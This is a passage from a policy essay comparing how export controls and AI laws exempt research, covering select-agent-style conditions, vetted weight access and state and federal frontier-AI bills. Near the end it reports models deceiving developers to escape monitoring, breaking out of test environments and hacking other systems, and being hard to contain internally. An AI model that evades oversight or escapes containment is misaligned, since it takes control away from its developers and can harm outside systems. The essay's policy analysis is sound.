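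Another case fits the committee's argument more closely because the alleged benefit didn't depend on theft. The committee obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering about a 12-year partnership with an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. According to the document, the partnership helped China "continuously narrow the technology gap with more advanced countries", though an institution describing its own achievements may exaggerate.

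The committee could fairly answer that its whole complaint is that the useful material was not controlled and so was legal to share. Ending the partnerships would then deny China the practical knowledge that people pick up by working together, though not the published results. The United States would also lose something. AIP reported that university associations argued that reviewing projects one by one leaves room for collaborations that reveal where China is already ahead.

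The evidence is thinner for frontier models. The reports cover AI as one field among many and concern government-funded work. Cutting university grants would hardly affect the companies that do most frontier training.

### The bill on Chinese partners

On 10 September 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Andy Barr introduced the *Protecting American Research and Talent Act* (2025) as S. 2755 and H.R. 5253. It would bar federal grants and contracts to universities for fundamental research in collaboration with a "covered entity". The bill takes its definition of fundamental research from the 1985 directive, which used it to identify work the government should leave alone, and would use it to identify collaborations the government may not fund.

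Covered entities include the Chinese military companies on the Pentagon's list, the "Seven Sons of National Defense" universities, which have close military ties, and every university in China's "Double First-Class" program, which includes leading institutions such as Peking and Tsinghua. Any foreign person with a degree from one of these universities is also covered, and "collaboration" includes sharing know-how or sponsoring a visa. The Chinese student in the radio-chip group needs no export license if the group intends to publish. Under this bill, the group could lose its federal grant if the student has a Tsinghua degree, although the phrase "for the specific purposes" of such research leaves that open to dispute.

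An agency could grant a waiver only if foreign students made up less than 15 percent of the university's enrollment and less than 5 percent of those students came from countries of concern. Many leading research universities would fail that test. The waiver was deliberately narrow, and Senator Cotton's office quoted Barr as wanting to limit "federal flexibility to approve exemptions".

Both bills went to committee the day their sponsors introduced them, and neither had moved by June 2026, according to the tracking sites Congress Docket and wtfvote.us. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

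A separate and broader measure, the SAFE Research Act, got further. Introduced by the Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, it passed the House that same day as part of the annual defense bill. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with "hostile foreign entities". According to STM and AAP (2025), two publishers' associations, it treated publishing a paper together as presumptive evidence of collaboration. BioCentury (2025) gave an example of a study the act would have made impossible, in which the National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities analyzed 8,575 tumors to find targets for immunotherapy. More than 750 scholars signed a letter against the act, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025).

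Congress left the act out of the final defense bill in December 2025. According to AIP, Congress extended a milder provision for a year. That provision discourages the Pentagon from funding fundamental research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions but allows waivers case by case. Agencies have since gone further on their own. Pentagon audits of universities had ended more than 80 collaborations by October 2026, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026).

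## The case for an exemption with conditions

The middle view accepts the critics' point that a model can do harm before anyone releases it, and the universities' point that most research should go on without a license. So research stays exempt only as long as it meets every stated condition.

The fundamental research exclusion already works this way to some extent, since a group loses it by giving its sponsor a veto over publication. But that condition encourages openness, whereas a rule for frontier weights would have to require some secrecy. Academics who study a frontier model have nearly always obtained it from someone else, so the rule would also have to cover material received from others, which the exclusion does not.

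### The conditions

No two proposals have the same list, but five conditions cover most of what people ask for:

1. The model stays under a ceiling, which can be an amount of training computation or a score on tests of dangerous abilities. This keeps a rule written for ordinary research from covering the few models that could do the most damage.
2. The group keeps the weights on secured computers, so that outsiders can't steal them.
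3. Only vetted people can reach the weights, because locks don't help against someone who has a key.
4. The group tells a regulator what it has, where it keeps it and what it is for. Otherwise anyone could call a project research and nobody would check.
5. The group doesn't pass the weights to anyone outside the project, including copies it has altered. A careful laboratory could otherwise share them with a slightly less careful one, and so on until they were public.

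The ceiling is the hardest condition to set. A computation limit is easy to check. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the abandoned export rule of January 2025 used one, covering closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But training a finished model a little further takes hardly any computation, so the limit has to count the original training too. Tests of ability come closer to measuring danger, though a model's score can rise with further training or better tools.

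Above the ceiling, the exemption could either end or become subject to the other four conditions. The second option is more useful because safety researchers most need to study the strongest models.

### Registering to study plague

American laboratories have lived with conditions much like these for more than two decades. After the 2002 bioterrorism act, the government drew up a list of a few dozen "select agents", such as anthrax, the Ebola virus and ricin, and rules for anyone who holds them. The rules, which appear in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's online text, have no general exemption for research. A university that wants to study plague has to go through these steps:

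1. The university names a Responsible Official, who must be physically present at the site and have the authority to make people comply.
2. It applies to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, for a certificate of registration. The Attorney General runs a security check on the official and on everyone who will have access. An approval lasts three years at most.
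3. It writes plans for security, for biosafety (keeping the organism from infecting people) and for accidents and thefts. Plague is in the most dangerous tier, so the laboratory also needs three physical barriers and its own assessment of each worker's suitability. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or else the barriers must hold until they do.
4. The CDC may inspect the site before it issues the certificate, which covers one location, named agents and named activities.
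5. To get a sample, the university needs the CDC to authorize a transfer from another registered laboratory. The authorization lasts 30 days and becomes void at once if any fact behind it changes.
6. Once work begins, inspectors can arrive without warning. The laboratory keeps an inventory and a log of everyone who enters, and tests its plans every year.

A person counts as having access if they could get hold of the organism, even if they never touch it. Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval for a few experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug when the pathogen isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control.

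The rules do contain smaller exemptions that end automatically. A hospital laboratory that finds plague in a patient's sample needs no registration if it secures the sample, reports it, and destroys or properly transfers it within seven days. The department can also exclude a weakened strain that poses no severe threat, but the exclusion ends if someone restores the strain's virulence. A model whose dangerous skills the developer has trained out is like the weakened strain, because a user with the weights may be able to train them back in.

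### When a laboratory breaks the rules

If the government suspends or revokes a laboratory's registration, the laboratory must immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow instructions on what to do with them. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* reserves suspension for imminent danger and revocation for a laboratory that is unwilling or unable to comply.

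The best-known case is Texas A&M University, where a worker caught an infection from *Brucella*, a bacterium listed as a select agent. According to the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, the university told the CDC in April 2007, a year after it had confirmed the illness (CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*). Inspectors visited that month and stopped the *Brucella* work two days after they finished. On 30 June the CDC extended the order to every select agent at the university, and in August it prolonged the suspension (AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M*, 2007). A CDC spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension.

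In 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty under the select agent rules, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*. The government had alleged, among other things, that researchers turned select agents into aerosols without the necessary approval (HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*). The university denied liability, as has everyone else who settled such a case.

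The penalty was severe, but the regulator had learned of the infection a year late because it relied on the university to report it. Notifying a regulator is the least burdensome of the five conditions and the easiest to break unnoticed.

The Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered organizations in 2024, about a third of them academic. It carried out 196 inspections and suspended or revoked no registrations. Laboratories reported 273 releases of agents, none of which made anyone ill. These are the program's own figures and rest partly on self-reporting, but they suggest that researchers can work under strict conditions without regular disasters or shutdowns.

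Model weights are in some ways harder to guard than plague samples. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing. A thief could also grow plague from a drop too small for anyone to miss, but that would take skill and a laboratory. But the computers that hold the weights can record every attempt to read them.

### Vetted access to AI models

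Several proposals would bring this kind of vetting to AI. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would let most developers go on publishing weights. Only credentialed researchers could download models that are above a safety threshold and have clear scientific value. Their examples of this kind of access are dbGaP and UK Biobank, two large stores of genetic and health data that researchers must apply to use. They also suggest sandboxes, isolated systems in which a wider group of researchers could do less risky experiments on a model without holding its weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of openness.

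Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes a similar scheme, but for open models. It rejects blanket export controls on them as easy to evade. Instead, developers would assess each model under independent oversight and restrict only high-risk ones to vetted researchers, who would get every component of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) is stricter about frontier models. Vetted organizations could use them for approved purposes, but nobody could publicly download the weights.

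Companies have begun to do some of this on their own. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have limited their strongest cybersecurity models to approved partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. Mozilla, one of Anthropic's partners, used Claude Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. That result favors vetted access, but each company picks its own partners, and a researcher whose work might embarrass the company has nobody to appeal to if refused.

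### Khawam's chokepoints

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The article opens with the order of 12 June 2026, which required a license before any foreign person could access two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including lawful users.

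If Khawam is right, a research exemption has to apply before publication, while somebody can still refuse access. When a developer hands weights to a laboratory, it knows who is asking, has time to check, and can attach conditions to the transfer. Once the weights are on a public website, the developer can no longer enforce conditions on research.

Khawam had already helped design a small exemption of this kind. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the best testers are foreign. Showing a British colleague the results can be a deemed export, and the research exclusion generally doesn't apply because the company keeps the results confidential. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) write that a license can take a month or more, while companies try to finish testing in weeks.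 A company may be tempted to use only American testers or test less.

They propose a safe harbor that would let approved organizations do this testing with foreign specialists without applying for a license each time. It could require that the specialists come from low-risk countries and that the organization screen its staff, follow biosecurity protocols, keep records for the government and accept periodic audits. Of the five conditions, this proposal meets the one on vetting, much of the one on security and part of the one on notice. It is also the most practical of the proposals, because the two agencies concerned could adopt it by changing their own regulations.

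### A request for a cyber model

Suppose a university group wants the weights of a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that it can measure how cheaply an attacker could remove the model's safeguards.

According to *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, the access researchers need varies greatly with their field. A hosted account would be enough if the group only wanted to count the flaws the model finds. But the group has to alter the model, so it needs either the weights or a sandbox that permits altering them.

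The model is over the ceiling because it took more than 10^26 operations to train and does very well on hacking tests. If exceeding the ceiling ends the exemption, the group needs a license. If it only triggers the other conditions, the group can continue with its request.

The university then puts the weights on an isolated system with encryption and a log of every access, and the researchers log in to work. Even without the risk of theft, the system would need to be cut off from the internet, because if the experiment succeeds, the group will have a skilled hacking model with no safeguards, and it shouldn't be able to reach anyone's real network.

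Then a regulator checks the professor, a postdoc and two doctoral students, one of whom is Chinese. The precedents differ on whether her nationality would disqualify her. The security check for select agents covers Americans and foreigners alike. Federal law bars citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents, but China isn't on that list. The safe harbor for biosecurity testing would be open only to people from low-risk countries, and would very likely exclude her. Because so many AI doctoral students are foreign, the choice between these approaches would affect universities more than any other detail of the rule.

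The group files its notice before the weights arrive. Fourteen days would be a reasonable time for a reply, since the health department allows itself that long for one of its select agent exemptions. When a new student joins, the group files an amendment and she waits. Some months later, the professor wants to train the model on fresh attack code to see how much better it gets. That looks a lot like giving a pathogen a new resistance, and a sensible rule would require separate approval for it.

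If a colleague in Toronto now asks for a copy of the altered model, the group has to refuse, but it can still publish its paper. If the paper describes a cheap way to remove safeguards, it will help anyone who has the weights of a similar model, and none of the five conditions prevents that. A reader who thinks such papers are the main danger will want secrecy rules like those in MIRI's draft treaty.

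Finally, one of the students copies the weights to a laptop to work over the holidays. The exemption ends that day, and the group must stop work, secure the weights and report what happened. Under the select agent rules, a laboratory has to report a loss even if it recovers the material. The university can wipe the laptop, but it can't prove that nobody copied the file before then.

### Is this licensing under another name?

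A researcher who can't start until an official approves her needs a license, whatever the statute calls it. The objection is therefore correct about the vetting condition, and select agent registration is a license by any normal definition.

The other conditions can apply without prior approval. A scientist can keep up to one milligram of botulinum toxin without registering or asking permission. She must record who receives any toxin she passes on and why they need it, and report anything suspicious. If the government thinks she broke the terms, it has to investigate. Under a license, she would need the government's approval first, and a slow or hostile office could stop her by not answering.

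So a conditional exemption can fully exempt most models while acting as a license for a few. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that even so, any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision, quick access to a court, and a censor who bears the burden of proof. The select agent rules would do badly on that test, because a laboratory that loses its registration appeals to the department that took it away and stays shut down in the meantime.

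Refusals are rare. In 2024 the program denied access to 18 people, while 8,902 held active security assessments. Some people who expected a refusal presumably never applied.

### Does it favor rich institutions?

The conditions favor large universities to some extent, which can spread the cost of guards, compliance officers and isolated computers over many projects. A 2010 executive order on pathogens, reproduced by CustomsMobile, records concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research.

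One answer is to share the secure computing environment, which is the expensive part. UT Austin runs one so that individual research teams don't have to build and certify their own, and a national facility could do the same for small colleges. A better answer may be to avoid giving researchers a copy of the weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells systems for this, describes a test in which an outside auditor supplies the questions and code and the developer supplies the weights. Both go into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look into, and the auditor receives only the results. A small college could use this as easily as Stanford. However, it suits agreed tests better than open-ended research, and the group in the example would need an enclave that let it alter the model.

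Funding for hosted access already exists but is patchy, and a researcher's chances of getting it depend partly on where she works. *After the Award* (2026) lists, among other programs, credits from Anthropic, grants tied to Stanford and the University of Toronto, and a scheme for Connecticut.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety that the restrictions are meant to protect. A researcher who can't meet the conditions for an American frontier model can usually download a Chinese one that is a few months behind, without any conditions. The conditions are therefore justified only while the controlled model can do something dangerous that freely available ones can't. The ceiling would have to rise as the free models improve.

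## How AI laws separate research from deployment

Few legislators have tried anything as elaborate as those five conditions. The AI laws now in force separate research from deployment in a sentence or two, and none of them uses the export rules' test of whether researchers intend to publish. Publishing a model's weights can take them out of the EAR, but under most AI laws publishing a model triggers the duties.

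Existing AI laws that exempt research identify it by who does the work, what the work is for, or whether anyone outside the organization can use the model. Most of these laws combine the tests, and the combinations leave different gaps.

### Who does the work

New York has the clearest exemption based on who the developer is. Governor Hochul signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it closely follows California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White). It applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and it separately classifies developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue as "large" developers.

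New York's RAISE Act exempts any accredited college or university that is doing academic research, and it also exempts Empire AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Empire AI is a group of New York universities and research institutes that share a state-backed computing center in Buffalo. It is presumably listed separately because it isn't itself a college.

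A Columbia laboratory that trains a frontier model for a paper is exempt from New York's law. If Columbia sold access to the same model, it would presumably lose the exemption, since selling access isn't academic research. The exemption doesn't cover a nonprofit laboratory outside any university, such as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, even if it does the same work and publishes all of it.

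MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that California has no such exemption. SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whether or not that revenue comes from AI. Stanford takes in several billion dollars a year from tuition, grants, its endowment and other sources. If it trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would on the face of it have the same duties as OpenAI, while Cornell would have none in New York.

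At the speed and price assumed for Nvidia's H100 chips in MIRI's draft treaty, a university would need about 3,200 chips running at full speed for a year, or roughly $100 million of hardware, to reach 10^26 operations. A computer science department couldn't afford that, but a consortium with state money could.

New York's exemption is also conditional, according to National Law Review. If Columbia trained a frontier model under the exemption and then sold it to a company, a law that puts its duties on whoever trained the model could miss both of them. The text that the legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by making the recipient the responsible developer, but only if the original developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it. A university that licensed the weights and kept some rights would have remained the developer,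 and whether it was still doing academic research would have been debatable.

Another change in New York's final act may matter more to universities than the exemption does. The original version covered distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. MultiState reports that the final version excludes distilled models. This exclusion applies no matter who trains the model. Distillation is the most likely way for a university to get something close to a frontier model, because it costs far less than training from scratch.

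### What the work is for

Article 2(6) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", whether by a university, a company or a hobbyist. Recital 109, in the act's explanatory preamble, adds that people who develop or use models for scientific research don't have to comply with the duties on general-purpose models, though the EU encourages them to do so voluntarily.

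The exemption applies only if scientific research is the model's "sole" purpose. A hospital that builds a model purely to study protein folding is exempt, but it loses the exemption if its staff also use the model to draft letters to patients, even if 99 percent of the use is still scientific.

California's purpose test is looser but also narrower. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The word "primary" leaves room for some incidental use, but the exemption covers only research on the model itself. The university group that wanted a cyber model's weights to test the model's safeguards would qualify, but a chemist who wanted the same model to plan experiments would not. The EU draws a similar distinction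 in recital 25, under which an ordinary AI system that scientists use in their research remains subject to the act.

Any purpose test is hard to apply to AI companies because they can describe nearly everything they do as research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", and it soon became one of the most widely used products in the world. The label wasn't false, since OpenAI learned a great deal from watching people use ChatGPT, but it had very little to do with how many people the system could affect. California's definition would correctly treat the launch as deployment because the public was using ChatGPT to write essays and code, whatever OpenAI was learning from them.

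### Whether outsiders get access

Most laws rely on access because it is much easier to check than purpose. Article 2(8) of the EU act excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 extends this to product-oriented research, so a company's whole development phase is outside the act, even if it intends to sell the result. Article 3(63) has the same effect because its definition of general-purpose AI models, the category that includes every frontier model, excludes models that a developer is still using for research, development or prototyping before marketing them.

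The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Supplying a model in the course of business can count as placing it on the market even if the company doesn't charge for it, so a free preview for commercial partners can trigger the law's duties.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services provided to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and others that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The rules are mainly about what the public sees, and providers whose services could sway public opinion must file their algorithms and pass a security assessment. The exemption fits that purpose, because a model that nobody outside the company can use won't influence public opinion. But it doesn't address theft or loss of control before release.

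California tried to cover that gap with SB 53, which has been in effect since January 2026. Its sponsors wrote it after the governor vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Developers must publish a transparency report on a new model only when they deploy it, but the law's other duties apply even before deployment. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which according to DLA Piper (2025) must cover how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from a model's internal use, including the risk that the model evades their oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

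That approach has spread. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A framework describes how a company behaves, so it can cover models the company keeps in-house as well as those it sells. The weakness is that the company writes the framework itself. California requires a developer to assess the risk of internal use and follow its own plan, but doesn't set a level of risk at which the developer must stop.

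The EU also has a confusing internal-use rule. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties on general-purpose models shouldn't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with "systemic risk" should always be subject to the relevant duties. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold every frontier model easily exceeds.

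The EU AI Act probably doesn't regulate a frontier model that its developer never places on the market. The duties fall on providers, and the articles define a model's provider as someone who places it on the market. The recital suggests that the Act might still cover such a model, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, not to override them. A company that plans to market its model has some duties before it does so. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. Once the model is on the market, the company must deal with risks from its development as well as its use.

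### The bills in Congress

No federal law yet separates research from deployment in any of these ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a survey in the newsletter Transformer, describes three serious proposals as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican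 Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows California's definition of "deploy" almost word for word, with the same exception for developing or evaluating a model. Its definitions and reporting duties contain no exemption for universities. A frontier developer is any entity that has trained a model above 10^26 operations or has started to, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts it. Size then determines how much the developer owes:

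| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | any | any | Report serious incidents within 72 hours; publish a report on each model it deploys |
| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor, and report on internal risks every three months |
| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed outside body to assess whether its safety measures are adequate, including for internal use |

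This handles universities better than California's law does. Stanford would easily meet the revenue test for a large developer but would spend far less than $1 billion on AI, so it would only have to report incidents and produce a report on any model it deployed.

The bill is worse at covering a company with no sales, because a developer must meet both tests to count as large. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, began with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company like that could spend $20 billion on training and, if it had no affiliates with revenue, would still have only the duties of the smallest frontier developer. It would not need a safety framework or reports on internal risk. California's revenue threshold has the same flaw. Revenue tests sensibly spare small businesses, but they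 also spare a company that does only frontier research.

The July text has one small research provision that other legislators could copy. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and the deception significantly raises catastrophic risk, it counts as a critical safety incident unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Without that exception, safety researchers would have to report tests that succeeded in provoking such deception.

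The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe release as the trigger for this requirement.

The SAFE draft would regulate much more of what happens inside a company. Government evaluators would work there and test models before both internal and external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They mention no research exemption in any of the three bills.

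The Great American AI Act, the earlier and larger package that the FRONTIER Act came out of, could have displaced the states' frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes her calling the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Under a federal minimum, New York could still exempt universities such as Cornell from its own rules, but not from a federal law that lacked the same exemption.

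### Four cases

Four examples show how the tests can give different results. In each, the model took more than 10^26 operations to train and the case falls within the jurisdiction of the law in question. Unless the table notes otherwise, the companies are large enough that every size-based duty applies to them.

| Law or bill | A university trains a frontier model for research | A company never offers its model to outsiders | A company gives chosen partners a research preview | A company uses an unreleased model to build the next one |
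|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt if research is the sole purpose | Probably exempt, but recital 97 leaves doubt | Duties apply if partners use it in their business | Probably exempt until release, with the same doubt |
| California SB 53 | Full duties if the university's revenue passes $500 million | Framework, regular risk summaries, incident reports | No release report if partners mainly evaluate the model | Framework and risk summaries must cover it |
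| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Exempt | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| China's 2023 measures | Exempt without a public service | Exempt | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Incident reports, and a report on any release | As in California, but almost nothing if the company has no revenue | As in California, and secret deployments can delay the report | Risk summaries every three months, plus outside assessment for the largest |
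| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | No release to approve | Depends on what counts as release | No approval until release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Depends on whether universities count as developers | Government tests before internal use | Government tests first | Government tests first, and possible limits on pace |

The laws differ most in how they treat universities, which pose the least risk. The same project could be exempt in New York and fully regulated in California.

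In Europe, whether a company that never sells its model is exempt depends on how it uses the model. A manufacturer that uses its own model to plan shifts is probably outside the act, though the shifts affect workers. A bank that uses its model to decide who gets a loan should comply under recital 97, because the model is essential to a service and affects customers' rights. In China, the bank is exempt from the 2023 measures as long as no member of the public uses the model directly, though other Chinese rules may apply.

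Companies have the most room to choose their own legal position when they preview a model. In Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, partners such as Mozilla were repairing their own software, not mainly evaluating the model, so the release looks like deployment under California's definition, even though Anthropic picked every partner. If Anthropic had given the same companies the same access and asked them to report how well the model found bugs, it could have argued that evaluation was the primary purpose, and Mozilla might have fixed just as many vulnerabilities. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also lets a developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, delay publishing its report if it sends the report to the government first.

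China's measures don't define "the public", so a preview for a few companies is probably exempt, but not certainly. It would be much harder to argue that a preview for ten thousand volunteers is exempt.

### When the model does the research

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and runs safety tests, which clearly count as research. In February its engineers start using the model to write training code for a successor. By April, hundreds of copies are designing and running experiments overnight, and people read the summaries in the morning. In July the company releases the successor and deletes the first model, which no customer ever used.

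Every step was research and development, and no outsider had access. China's measures, or a law that only regulates release, would not have covered the first model, although it ran at scale for months on the company's computers. Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would have tested it before the engineers began using it in February. California's law falls in between, since the company would have had to assess the risk, follow its own framework and send the state a summary.

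In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, "led" is imprecise, and the estimate doesn't separate unreleased models from the versions customers can buy. But even if the true August share were half as large, it would still have grown more than tenfold in six months.

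The usual reasons for exempting research weaken when a model does the work. In an ordinary laboratory, people can run only so many experiments, and the effects of a mistake usually stay in the lab. A model that writes code and launches its own experiments needs access to the company's computers, and may have access to the next model's training process. If it has goals its developers didn't intend, that access puts it in a better position to pursue them than chatting with a customer would. Representative Jacobs cites models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems, which suggests that the danger can start before release.

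A release rule can also make the problem bigger. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think this is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

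That last option would fully comply with a law that regulates only release. A company that decided a model was too dangerous for customers could use it to develop the next model instead, and stricter release rules would make this more attractive. If the MONITOR Act works as Hashim and colleagues describe, a developer refused approval could do the same. Anthropic told Axios that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which leaves open what happens to the models in the meantime.

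The Axios report describes what employees believe, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to reporters. Still, it is unusual for people inside a company to think its best product is unsafe to sell, and they know more about these models than any legislator does. In September, before the report came out, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for models to be examined before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (letter published by ARI, 2026).

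There are decent arguments for exempting internal use. A company knows who its own staff are, can log everything a model does and can switch it off. Internal use also includes most of the work on making models safer. If engineers needed a government test before they could run a new model on their own code, they would study its faults later, or on a weaker model. Faster research also brings an advantage over foreign competitors, which is one of the main reasons the companies are building these models.

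Those arguments are reasons against requiring approval for every internal experiment, but not against mandatory reporting, which takes little effort and is already law in California. They also rely on a company being able to log and switch off its own models, so they are weaker if, as Axios reported, some of those models have been hard to contain.

Drawing the line inside a company is harder. Developers have to test a model as soon as it can produce an answer, and versions of the same model change from week to week, so a rule that began at first use would regulate training itself. SB 53 requires developers to review their safety assessments before they use a model "extensively" for internal work, and lets them decide what counts as extensive. The July text of the FRONTIER Act omits that word, so the review would come before a decision to use the model internally at all. A workable rule might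 start when a model can change code, use computing power or start training runs without a person approving each step. Companies can count those permissions, and they are more closely related to the danger than whether the work is called "research" or "deployment".

None of this will be binding in Washington soon. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that delay the draft's biggest problem. Anthropic's reported rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent took six months.

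## Whether intent to publish can mark the line

Unlike most AI laws, export law exempts research because the researchers are going to publish it. This makes sense for a paper on radio chips. If the whole world can read the design next month, the government gains almost nothing by making a university get a license before a Chinese student sees it this month. But that reasoning assumes publication and covers only the extra harm of telling a few people early.

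Most of the harm from dangerous model weights comes from publishing them. Suppose two companies have each trained a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and BIS has put such weights on the control list. The first company keeps its weights on a secure system that only forty engineers can access, and it may need a license for each of the six who are foreign. The second company plans to post its weights for anyone to download. Its foreign engineers can work on the model without a license because section 734.8 exempts research intended for publication, and once the weights are on a public website, they are outside the EAR.

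So the company that showed the model to six foreigners has to ask permission, while the one that gave it to everyone doesn't. Governments have faced versions of this paradox before, with encryption, hacking tools and bird flu, and BIS faced it with model weights in January 2025.

### Encryption source code

Until 1996 the State Department licensed exports of encryption software under its weapons rules, because American intelligence agencies didn't want foreigners to have codes the agencies couldn't break. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the department whether he could publish a short encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The department told him he needed a license, and in 1995 he sued.

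Officials tried to separate knowledge from tools by looking at the medium. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer named Phil Karn export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had encryption source code printed in it. It then ruled that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition.

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved export control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. His executive order told officials to control the software because of its "functional capacity", regardless of any information it also carried, and the department denied encryption the exemption that other published software enjoyed. Printed books remained exempt. In 1997 volunteers in Europe showed that this distinction did little to contain encryption software. The makers of the encryption program PGP had legally shipped its source code out of the United States as more than 6,000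 printed pages, and the volunteers scanned them and compiled a working copy.

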